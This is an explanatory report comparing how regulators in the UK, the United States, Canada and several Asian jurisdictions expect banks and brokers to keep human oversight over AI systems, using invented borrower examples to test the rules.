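The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful and warns against treating it as a box-ticking exercise, but it leaves each firm to work out how to tell the two apart. Suppose a bank's chatbot holds 20,000 conversations a month, and one in a hundred involves somebody in serious trouble. A team leader who reads ten random transcripts a week and signs a form to confirm it will see such a conversation about once every ten weeks. The bank will have a complete record of the reviews, but the oversight will be nearly useless. Reading ten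 transcripts chosen because the customer mentioned a death, an illness or a missed payment would take the same time and could reveal a serious case within the first week.

### The Mills Review and the five roles

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, published his review on 6 July 2026. He drew on 140 written submissions, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, and meetings with firms, academics and consumer groups. The Review classifies AI by the role left to people, using a five-level scale adapted from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. The table gives the scale, with the Review's examples and its view of how well two of the instruments work at each level.

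| Level and human role | What happens | Example | Senior Managers Regime | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | A person uses AI as a tool | AI summarises product terms | Works | Works |
| 2. Collaborator | A person and AI plan and act together | They compare savings products | Works | Works |
| 3. Consultant | AI leads and recommends, a person guides it and decides | AI drafts a plan for switching provider | Works, if people challenge the AI | Works, with questions about fair value |
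| 4. Approver | AI prepares an action, a person authorises it | AI fills in a transfer for sign-off | More complex, as oversight gets harder | More complex, as consent and understanding get harder to show |
| 5. Observer | AI acts within set limits, a person monitors | AI carries out actions and logs them | Under pressure | Under pressure |

The approver at level 4 is a human in the loop, and the observer at level 5 is a human on the loop. Mills doesn't expect every use of AI to move up the scale and thinks few parts of finance will become fully autonomous.

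Mills's main finding on regulation is that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound". The firms and other bodies that responded did not ask for a different system, and no firm wanted to change how the Senior Managers Regime assigns accountability. Respondents asked for clarity on how to apply the rules as people do less of the work. The finding deserves some caution because Mills helped to build the Consumer Duty, as he acknowledges, and regulated firms have an interest in keeping rules that let them choose their own controls. Their agreement shows that they find the framework acceptable, but it is weaker evidence that the framework protects customers.

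The Review expects strain at level 5, where the senior manager remains accountable but may struggle to control the system or to prove having done so. Both are harder if the model drifts after launch or nobody can fully interpret it. Mills describes a possible gap in which an AI-mediated decision harms someone and the regulator cannot identify who was responsible in practice. Better testing tools and future models that are easier to explain might narrow this gap. Respondents thought clearer guidance on "reasonable steps" would give firms more confidence to delegate.

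The Consumer Duty is also hard to apply at this level, for a different reason. If an agent makes thousands of small choices for a customer over several years, it is difficult to tell whether she understood them, and consent given once at the start may no longer mean much. She may lose money before she notices. Mills suggests that outcomes also become hard to demonstrate in systems that act too fast for human review, where supporters often recommend outcome-based rules.

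Some risks also do not show up in any one firm's results. If many lenders rent the same model, each lender's figures may look acceptable even though the model rejects the same kind of applicant at all of them. Mills therefore recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to look for patterns across firms. According to The Paypers, the FCA has taken up six of his seven recommendations. It declined to create a new public service to improve people's financial capability and will extend existing work instead.

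### How much British firms have automated

The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms about AI every two years and published the fourth survey on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86 percent used AI, against 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022. These percentages are not strictly comparable because, according to a Legal 500 article of 23 November 2026, the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. The same article reports that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire.

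Among those 105 firms, 80 percent had already deployed AI agents, but most of these agents recommend actions that people then decide on and carry out. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), only 2 percent of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10 percent expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even including planned deployments. Firms were more willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding and customer communications. Most of these agents sit at level 3 or 4 on the Mills scale. Chatbots are a partial exception, because no employee reads each reply before the customer does.

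The 2024 survey of 118 firms asked about uses of AI, not agents. It found that 55 percent of uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but left critical or ambiguous ones to a person. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that 2 percent of uses involved fully autonomous decision-making. The 2 percent figure for 2026 does not show that nothing has changed, because it is a share of firms rather than of uses.

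The figures on suppliers should worry senior managers more. Outside suppliers provide 39 percent of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, and 53 percent of the high-materiality ones. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times's coverage, reports that only 24 percent of firms claimed a deep understanding of these outside systems, while 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. A manager at a firm that relied on those assurances might find it hard to convince the FCA that doing so was a reasonable step. By their own account, firms seem to know less about their systems than managers would need to meet the regime's demands.

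### The "wait and see" dispute

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI in finance. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests for shocks that AI might cause. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would put them under the regulators' direct oversight.

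All three rejected the "wait and see" label, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026). In a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, pointed to SS1/23, whose drafters had deliberately included factors relevant to AI, and to discussions with banks' chief risk officers about applying it to machine learning. The Bank was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of trading agents, to learn when the agents might all move the same way together. The Treasury replied that existing rules already required firms to manage the risks of AI, and that it expected to make its first designation decisions during 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

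The letter is a fair answer to the accusation of idleness, but a weaker answer to the complaint behind it, because most of the items it lists are monitoring or discussion. When Breeden wrote, more than a year after the regime began, no provider had been designated. The Bank agreed that stress tests would be valuable and described scenario work in progress, but did not commit to the dedicated AI exercise that the Committee had asked for.

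The Bank's position changed at the end of June, when Breeden signalled for the first time that increasingly capable agents would need bespoke regulation. Breeden said that existing frameworks had not anticipated autonomous agents and that firms probably could not have a person approve everything an agent does, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). The FCA has not changed its position. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled out AI-specific rules in December 2025 on the grounds that the technology changes "every three to six months", according to Braidwood (2026), and told the Committee on 13 October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of existing powers. The two authorities may end up taking different approaches to the same agent.

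### Results or process?

British regulators describe their approach as outcomes-focused. The Consumer Duty fits this description in one respect, because a bank with faultless paperwork can still be in breach if bereaved customers keep suffering harm it could have prevented. Much of the rest is process regulation. The "reasonable steps" standard concerns what a manager does, and SS1/23 sets expectations about model lists, validation and governance. In the October examples, the praise and criticism of firms mostly concerned how well they had prepared.

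No British rule sets a maximum error rate for AI. The FCA does not specify what share of vulnerable customers a chatbot may overlook, or how far refusal rates may differ between groups of borrowers. The chatbot that passed on 70 percent of the customers in serious trouble would be an improvement if the bank's telephone staff had passed on only 60 percent, but the other 30 percent would still get no help. The Duty allows the bank to argue that it has improved outcomes, and a supervisor to reply that the bank should have foreseen the harm to the customers the chatbot missed.

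A fixed target of, say, 90 percent would make it clear whether the bank complied. But the bank could reach it by sending everyone who types "sorry" to an adviser, which would leave the widow in a long queue behind people who had mistyped their postcode. A sensible figure for loan arrears would probably also be wrong for travel insurance. Without a number, however, it is harder for firms to know in advance whether they comply. At the Bank's roundtables, firms supported the regulatory framework, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. But they also reported that their risk departments were approaching AI cautiously and perhaps delaying its use, partly because they wanted to demonstrate compliance comprehensively. Uncertainty about outcomes can therefore lead firms to create more internal process than the regulator asked for.

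Britain also relied on broad principles before the 2008 financial crisis. The Consumer Duty goes further by requiring firms to collect evidence on their own customers, and the approach will work only as well as that evidence. A bank that has never compared bereaved borrowers with others cannot tell its supervisor how the bereaved borrowers fare. An examiner who finds no such comparison has found a failure in the bank's process but still does not know the outcomes for those borrowers.

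The approach also depends on having a regulated firm to hold responsible. If the widow had asked a general-purpose chatbot instead of her bank's, its maker would normally have owed her nothing under the Duty, and she could not have complained to the Ombudsman about a bad answer. About 26 percent of British consumers trust such tools for financial advice, according to Mills, and The Paypers reports that only 40 percent realise they have no recourse after acting on that advice. Rathi told the Committee that the boundary of regulation might eventually need to move, and that this was a question for society and Parliament.

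### The right to a person in data law

Only data protection law gives British customers a general right to human intervention in automated financial decisions. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, with the same Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

The old article, like the EU's, restricted significant decisions made by machine alone by default. The new articles allow a firm to make such decisions on almost any lawful ground, including its own legitimate interests, provided that it puts safeguards in place. The firm must tell people about the decision and enable them to comment on it, obtain human intervention from the firm, and contest the result.

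If the self-employed plasterer applies in Britain, the bank may therefore let its model refuse her without an officer looking at her file. The bank no longer has to argue that automation was necessary for a contract. But if she asks, someone at the bank has to look at her case, and she can explain that her income fell because she broke her wrist.

Stricter rules remain for sensitive information such as health data. A firm may base a significant automated decision on it, even partly, only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. These rules could apply to a chatbot that decides on payment breaks. If a borrower tells the chatbot that she has depression, and it uses that fact to grant or refuse a break without human involvement, the bank must meet one of those conditions.

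The safeguards apply only when a decision involves "no meaningful human involvement". Under the Act, firms judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. An officer who signs refusals without reading them would presumably not count as meaningful involvement, but one who reads the file and agrees with the model probably would. The applicant would then have no right under these articles to have the decision reviewed. An EU borrower would still have that right, because the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever automated processing plays a part. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but are not bound by it, because the Court of Justice made it after Brexit. It is therefore uncertain whether a British credit agency makes a "decision" when a lender follows its score.

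None of this would have helped the widow when she wrote to the chatbot, because it made no decision about her that she could contest. The Consumer Duty was the bank's only reason to make a person available to her. She might have had a decision to contest if the chatbot had refused her request for a payment break, provided the refusal affected her seriously enough to count as significant. The Act lets ministers specify by regulation which decisions count as significant and what counts as meaningful human involvement.

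## What do supervisors in the United States and Canada expect?

No federal statute in the United States specifically governs how banks use AI. The same lending, payments and consumer protection laws apply whether a clerk or a model does the work, and examiners judge whether a bank's controls suit its risks. Britain takes a similar approach, but the US has no equivalent of the Consumer Duty, and its agencies have recently narrowed the grounds on which examiners can criticise a bank. If a US bank refuses a self-employed plasterer a loan, her main protection is a 1974 fair-lending law that requires the bank to tell her why. Canada's banking supervisor has set out its expectations for all models, including AI, in one guideline that takes effect in May 2027.

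### The OCC's framework for examiners

The newest federal document is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November. Its title reflects an order President Trump signed on 29 September, which replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in government usage, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, that definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it includes a model that ranks loan applicants. The bulletin does not use the term in its usual sense of a machine far more capable than any human.

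The framework, which the OCC (2026) published with the bulletin, is a manual for examiners. They may use it to spot issues specific to AI while reviewing a bank's ordinary risks, such as credit and operational risk, but they should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC says the framework creates no new supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC wrote the framework with AI assistance, and according to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

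The OCC's main principle is that controls should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

Sixteen components are grouped under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Suppose the hypothetical bank uses an AI agent built on a language model to read applications and tax returns, then approve or refuse loans of up to 5,000 dollars. For purpose, an examiner would look for a record of what the agent may do, including the 5,000-dollar limit. Risk concerns the harm if the agent gets a decision wrong. Control covers the safeguards against unsafe actions, from data quality to cybersecurity. Oversight concerns who watches the agent and who is accountable for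 it. For resilience, the examiner would ask how the bank would stop the agent and keep lending if the agent failed. For assurance, the examiner would ask what evidence shows that the safeguards still work.

If the agent refuses an application for 8,000 dollars, the bank may have a control failure even if the refusal was correct. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), the OCC allows examiners to treat activity outside an approved purpose as a control failure, however reasonable the result looks. Here the framework works like a process rule, because the bank did not keep to a limit it had set.

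### Four tiers, and what a reviewer is worth

The OCC offers a method for sorting AI uses by risk. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists its seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well people can explain the output, and where the system came from. The OCC sets no scoring formula or fixed controls for any tier. The profiles and examples below are the OCC's, as Crowell & Moring summarise them. The last column applies them to the invented bank.

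| Tier | Typical profile | OCC's examples | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly, hard to reverse, high impact, at least partly autonomous | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payment agent | The agent refuses loans by itself |
| 2. High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, with a person on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting, messages to customers that an agent initiates | The agent recommends, and officers usually follow it |
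| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision, with a mandatory person in the loop | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos | The agent summarises files, and an officer decides |
| 4. Low | No customer or financial data, no direct action | General questions from employees | Staff ask a chatbot about office procedures |

Human review helps determine the tier. An American bank could argue that its agent belongs in a lower tier because an officer approves each decision, which gives the bank a reason to appoint an officer who approves everything. In the European Union, by contrast, the Commission's view is that a credit-scoring system stays high-risk however many officers check it.

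The OCC anticipated this and cautions against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that reviewers may need to know the subject, see the relevant information, have the capacity for the work and be allowed to refuse, change or stop what the system does. A high volume of approvals can undermine the review. Capacity is the easiest of these for an examiner to check. If the bank assigns its 3,000 monthly refusals to one full-time officer, who works about 160 hours a month, the officer has 3.2 minutes for each file, which is less time than it would take to read two years of a plasterer's tax returns.

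The OCC does not state how many minutes of review would be enough, and it is unlikely to. Its regulation on guidance, which CustomsMobile reproduces, commits it to limiting its use of numerical thresholds and to making clear that any it uses are only examples.

Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that the OCC bulletin covers national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. State-chartered banks have other examiners. State supervisors published their own AI framework through the Conference of State Bank Supervisors in September.

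### What happened to SR 11-7

From 2011 to 2026 American banks managed their models under SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued. The agencies expected banks to have each model validated by people who had not built it, to review it at least once a year, and to subject it to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get changes made. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shared guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

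The new guidance keeps effective challenge but loosens much else. According to Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, the 2011 text set no size threshold, whereas the agencies expect the new one to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules no longer count as models. Banks may choose how often to validate their models, and if the business need is urgent they may use a model before validating it, with tighter limits or closer monitoring in the meantime. The agencies also say that non-compliance with the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although examiners can still act if poor model management results in a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

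At the same time, the OCC withdrew older documents listed in its *Model Risk Management* (2026), including its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. An appendix to that guidance covered soundness and compliance problems in these models, the kind used to refuse the plasterer.

A footnote that may matter more than any of these changes excludes generative and agentic AI because such systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", but keeps ordinary statistical models and other machine learning in scope. The April principles on testing and validation therefore apply if a conventional model puts the plasterer's chance of default at 14 percent, but not if the language-model agent refuses her. These newer, less predictable systems had no model risk guidance of their own from April until the OCC released its framework in November, and state-chartered banks still have none for them from their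 federal supervisors. The three agencies promised a request for information on the subject. According to Crowell & Moring, Reuters reported in October that all three were asking banks about their AI controls.

The split fits poorly with the OCC's own principle, because the plasterer suffers the same harm either way, yet which document an examiner opens first depends on the type of technology. There is a practical case for the split, since validators can compare a scoring model's predictions with later defaults, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier may change it without the bank's knowledge. A second National Law Review article reports that the OCC wants testing to account for such differences.

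### Fair lending: reasons and results

Unlike either document, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives the plasterer something she can use against the bank. The Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require a lender to notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. If it refuses, it must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and it may not simply reply that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

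That duty constrains the choice of model. Suppose a typical approved applicant has a 5 percent chance of default and the plasterer has a 14 percent chance. The bank can estimate how much each fact about her contributed to the nine-point difference. Perhaps irregular income contributed 5 points, a recent change of address 2, high card balances 1.5 and everything else 0.5. The bank would then report the first three. But the estimates depend partly on which applicants she is compared with. Compared with approved self-employed applicants, her irregular income might explain very little, and her card balances might contribute most.

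The problem is worse with a language model. If the bank asks the agent why it refused an applicant, the agent will produce a fluent explanation that may not match the actual reasons for the decision. A bank that copies this explanation into its letter to the applicant risks breaking the law, even if the refusal itself was sound.

U.S. federal law does not entitle an applicant who is denied credit to have a person review the decision. If she thinks the lender's reasons are wrong, she can write to the lender, apply elsewhere, complain to a regulator or sue. When the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to learn which agency supplied it and to dispute errors in it.

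The Act also forbids discrimination based on traits including race, sex, religion, age and marital status. Lenders and regulators have long recognised two ways to break this rule. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of such a trait. Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that disproportionately harms one group, either without enough business justification or when a less discriminatory policy would serve the lender as well. Disparate impact is the nearest American law has come to an outcome-based rule for credit models, because a plaintiff need not prove intent to discriminate.

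The invented bank approved women at 83 percent of the rate for men. That would pass the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from employment law, which treats a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign. But the bank's trial loans to refused applicants had shown that the model overstated women's risk, so a more accurate model would have approved more women at no cost to the bank. On those facts a disparate-impact claim would be strong, though a disparate-treatment claim would be weak unless someone had given the model applicants' sex or deliberately chosen a stand-in for it.

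In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, issued a final rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Deliberate use of a proxy for a protected characteristic remains illegal. The OCC had already told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact. The ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reports that the agency then proposed to scrap a home-loan data system it had used since 1979 to monitor fair lending. According to Mondaq's *OCC Announces Guidance Reducing Compliance Scope For Community Banks*, OCC examiners have not had to carry out fair-lending risk assessments at community banks on a recurring schedule since January 2026.

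Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage applicants can bring them. States also have their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over allegations that its AI underwriting had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims, so a judge could disagree with the Bureau.

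The change also affects what bank examiners can do. Since 2 November the OCC can issue a Matter Requiring Attention only for an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that materially threatens the bank. Wrongly refusing creditworthy women costs the bank some profit but is unlikely to endanger it. If the refusals no longer violate federal law either, an examiner who discovers them may be unable to issue a formal criticism.

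A bank that wants to check whether its model disadvantages women may not have the data to do so. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about sex or race on consumer loans other than mortgages, so the bank would have to infer sex from first names or use the regulation's exception for self-testing. It also could not fix the model by setting a separate cut-off for women, since that would be disparate treatment. It would need to find which neutral input, such as a gap in employment, is causing the error and correct that.

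### Brokers must supervise, and sometimes approve

Securities firms have a different supervisor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. FINRA reminded firms in a 2024 notice on language models that its rules are technology-neutral. Rule 3110 requires each firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, with written procedures and named supervisors. A firm that uses AI to review employees' emails must therefore consider the tool's accuracy and the integrity of its data as part of that system.

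One older rule does require human review. Under Rule 2210, a registered principal, meaning a qualified supervisor, must approve most retail communications before first use. Retail communications are messages that reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, so a principal would have to approve a market newsletter that a language model writes for 4,000 customers. A chatbot's answer to one customer usually counts as correspondence, which the firm may review afterwards on a risk basis. If 4,000 customers ask the chatbot the same question, they may therefore receive much the same content as the newsletter without a principal having approved it.

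FINRA's 2026 oversight report describes the risk that AI agents will act without human validation, exceed their authority or leave a trail that is hard to audit. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, but does not require them to do so.

### Colorado's right to a human review

Some states go further than the federal government. In 2024 Colorado passed the best-known state AI law, which included a right to appeal to a human against adverse decisions in areas such as lending. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before its main duties had applied. The new statute, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

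The law covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including decisions about credit. After an adverse outcome, the business must explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable. The attorney general enforces the law, and applicants cannot sue under it.

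If the plasterer lives in Denver and the bank refuses her a loan this month, she has no right to a review. If it refuses her in January, she can ask for one and explain about her broken wrist, much as a European borrower can under the Consumer Credit Directive. The lender could argue that a review isn't "commercially reasonable", especially for a small loan, where half an hour of an officer's time could cost more than the loan earns. A national bank might also argue that federal banking law overrides the state's.

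### Canada's single guideline

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and federally regulated insurers, published the final version of Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI expects institutions to know what models they have, rate the risk of each, and govern each model from design to retirement.

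E-23 is closer to SR 11-7 than the American replacement for SR 11-7 is. E-23 is broader than either in one respect, because its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, with no exception for generative systems. An institution would list the scoring model and the language-model agent in the same inventory and rate them on the same scale. E-23 has no 30-billion-dollar threshold, though OSFI expects smaller institutions to do less.

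OSFI addresses human oversight mainly through a model's risk rating. It expects an institution to consider the model's autonomy when setting the rating, along with its complexity, its data and its effect on customers. A higher rating calls for more demanding review, approval and monitoring, but nobody has to approve individual decisions. A Canadian bank could therefore let the agent refuse the plasterer on its own, provided that the bank had taken this autonomy into account in the rating and could show the review, approval and monitoring that followed.

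E-23 is guidance, like its American counterparts, but OSFI has not promised to refrain from criticising institutions that ignore it. An institution that falls short can expect questions and possibly closer supervision. The guideline gives customers no rights, but since September 2023 Quebec's private-sector privacy law has allowed a person subject to an exclusively automated decision to ask for the reasons and put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Canada's large banks fall mainly under the federal privacy statute, which contains no such right.

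### Flexibility or uncertainty?

Under non-binding guidance, a bank can validate a low-risk model every three years, or replace a weak human check with a better automated one, without seeking permission. The agencies can also revise guidance faster than legislators can amend a statute, and the OCC calls its framework a living document. If a rule written in 2023 had required a person to approve every chatbot reply, it would probably look misguided by now.

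The industry complains that freedom without a standard leaves banks guessing. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion piece about the April text, objects that bankers must sort out many concerns about agentic AI for themselves. A blog post from FINOS, an open-source foundation for finance, adds that a generative lending system is no less regulated than before, because fair-lending law, credit-reporting law and state rules still apply, but that the bank has lost the single framework it used to defend a model. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* similarly argues that the footnote gives banks no reprieve.

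Banks' behaviour suggests that the legal label matters less than the agencies intend. SR 11-7 was also guidance, yet banks built departments around it, and in 2019 the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule for congressional review purposes. The OCC said that banks need not assess themselves against its framework, but within three weeks several law firms had published advice on preparing for it. Law firms profit from such advice, but a bank that expects examiners to use the framework's sixteen headings has good reason to prepare for each of them.

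A binding rule can also protect a lender in a way that guidance cannot. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that relied in good faith on an official rule of the Bureau, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A bank that stopped testing for disparate impact because of the April rule could use that defence against a claim under the Act, though not under the Fair Housing Act or state law. Following the OCC's framework does not provide this defence, because the framework is neither a Bureau rule nor an interpretation of one. Claims under the Act can come up to five years after the event, so if the language-model agent refuses the plasterer today for reasons that the bank cannot accurately state, she could still sue in 2031.

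## Which Asian regulators require human approval, and which leave the choice to the firm?

Among the main Asian regimes, Hong Kong's securities regulator comes closest to requiring human approval. It expects a person to check a language model's output before investment advice reaches a client. Thailand's central bank lists banking decisions that must involve people, including loan approvals, but its wording seems to let banks automate them under supervision. South Korea's AI law requires human supervision of AI that screens loans but does not specify the form of supervision. Singapore's October 2026 guidelines leave the form to the firm and scale the controls to the harm a system could do.

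### Thailand: participation or oversight

The Bank of Thailand, which supervises the country's banks, issued its policy on AI risk on 12 September 2025. Under the policy, a bank should have "human participation or human oversight" whenever it uses AI for a "strategic" function, according to *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026), a paper on software that AI agents write for regulated firms. These functions include approving credit, account openings, deposits, withdrawals and transfers.

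The list is broad and would cover the plasterer's loan application if the invented bank lent in Bangkok. Whether an officer would have to approve the decision depends on what "oversight" means.

The Bank of Thailand's wording suggests that no officer has to approve each decision. The policy refers to both participation and oversight, and it would not need both terms if oversight meant approving each decision. The policy also covers transfers. If a bank handled 200,000 transfers a day and a person needed 30 seconds to approve each one, approvals would take about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 full-time staff, for payments that customers expect to arrive within seconds. The Bank of Thailand is very unlikely to have meant this, and the same phrase governs loans, so they probably don't need individual approval either.

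Some evidence supports a stricter reading. Kang sorts AI coding tasks into three tiers and puts anything that touches a strategic function in the strictest, where a person approves both the plan and the release. But Kang is writing about approval of code. An engineer who approves lowering a bank's refusal threshold from 10 percent to 9 does not review any of the hundreds of people the new rule will refuse. Kang also notes that no authority has validated the paper's reading of the policy.

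A human-on-the-loop arrangement would therefore probably satisfy the policy, but a committee that only reviewed quarterly totals might not. The Bank of Thailand singled out these functions for human involvement, and the committee's review would add little to the board's general responsibility for AI.

Accounts of the policy's legal force differ. Kang describes it as a mandate, while the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) calls it voluntary. Thales' sales brochure *Complying with the Bank of Thailand (BOT) AI Risk Management Guidelines* gives the policy's title as a "Policy Guideline" and lists what institutions "should" do, with controls scaled to risk and business impact. The policy is best understood as a supervisory expectation, so a Thai bank that ignored it would have to explain why at its next examination but would not have broken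 a statute.

The policy also encourages firms to tell customers when they use AI and to let them opt out, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. For an applicant with an unusual file, opting out could help more than an appeal. If the plasterer knows that models handle irregular incomes badly, she can ask for a person to assess her application before it is refused, but most applicants will not know this.

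Thailand's data protection regulator has also addressed human review. According to Mondaq's *AI Governance In Thailand*, the regulator revised its draft guidance on AI after consultations in February and March 2026. In this second draft, it told organisations to explain automated decisions with significant effects, such as credit approvals, and to offer "a genuine right to human review" by someone with the authority and information to override the system. Legal 500's *Thailand's PDPC AI Guidance* (2026) reports that the final guidance, published in October, expressly has no binding effect and does not determine liability. Thailand's data protection statute has no article on automated decisions comparable to Article 22 of the GDPR, so a refused borrower could cite the guidance, but a court would not have to follow it.

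Thailand's capital markets firms answer to a different authority, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mondaq's *Thailand's AI And Machine Learning Governance Framework For Capital Markets* describes the Commission's earlier AI framework as a best-practice manual rather than a set of prescriptive rules. The Commission published a revised edition, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework and Handbook*, in August 2026.

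Thailand may yet adopt firmer rules. It had no general AI statute in the spring of 2026, according to Mondaq's *Comprehensive Policy*, but the government's draft principles for such a law would let a central agency and the sector regulators decide which uses are high-risk. The Bank of Thailand already has a list of strategic functions that it could propose as high-risk.

### Hong Kong: a check before the client sees it

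In November 2024, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) sent the firms it licenses a circular on language models. The circular classes using a model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. For these uses, the SFC expects a person to review the output for factual accuracy before the firm passes it on. It also expects firms to validate and monitor the model, test whether its answers change when a client rewords the question, and tell clients that they are dealing with AI.

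This expectation is prescriptive because it specifies the step and its timing. It would make it hard for a broker to run a chatbot that recommends funds to clients on its own. If the chatbot drafted 600 recommendations a day and each took four minutes to check, the reviews would take 40 hours a day, or five full-time staff. American brokers are usually allowed to review a chatbot's individual conversations afterwards.

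The check is for factual errors, however, so it can miss unsuitable advice. If the chatbot recommends a bond fund to a retired client and gives the annual fee as 0.4 percent when it is 1.4 percent, a reviewer with the fund's documents open should catch the error. But if the fee is right, the client needs the money next year, and the fund charges a penalty for early withdrawal, a reviewer who looks only for factual errors would let the draft through. The SFC's separate conduct rules require the broker to recommend only suitable products, whoever or whatever wrote the recommendation. A sensible broker would have the same person check both accuracy and suitability.

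The SFC's circular has a narrow scope because the regulator was concerned about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently. The circular does not require a person to approve the output of an ordinary statistical model that ranks funds. Firms using such a model must follow the SFC's conduct rules, but they can choose their own controls. A circular is not legislation, although the SFC can treat a firm's disregard for one as evidence about whether the firm is fit to hold a licence.

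The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises Hong Kong's banks, has been less specific. In August 2024 it wrote to banks about using generative AI with customers and suggested keeping a human in the loop, especially early in a deployment, to make sure the output is accurate and not misleading. It also said banks should consider letting customers opt out or ask for human intervention where practicable.

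The Authority's approach differs from the SFC's because it refers to early stages. A bank could have staff approve every chatbot reply for three months, count the corrections, and relax the check once they became rare. The Authority thus treats human review partly as a way to collect evidence about the system, and the bank decides when it has enough. A reviewer hired to confirm accuracy would not have helped the widow in the British example, because the chatbot told her nothing false.

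### Mainland China: the bank sets the trigger

Mainland China's banking regulator addressed human review before language models arrived. Its interim measures on internet loans, issued in July 2020, cover online bank lending, where a risk model often approves loans automatically. They require each bank to set up manual review as a necessary supplement to automatic approval, and to define the conditions that trigger a review and the procedure that reviewers follow.

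These measures bind banks, which makes them stronger than anything in Thailand's policy or Hong Kong's circulars. But they require much less than human approval of every loan, and their effect depends heavily on what triggers a review. A trigger based on closeness to the invented bank's cut-off would miss the plasterer, but one based on irregular income would catch her. The regulator can see from the bank's written conditions which trigger the bank chose and whether the conditions cover the cases the model handles worst.

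China's personal information law, in force since November 2021, lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests. The person can also refuse a decision made only by automated means.

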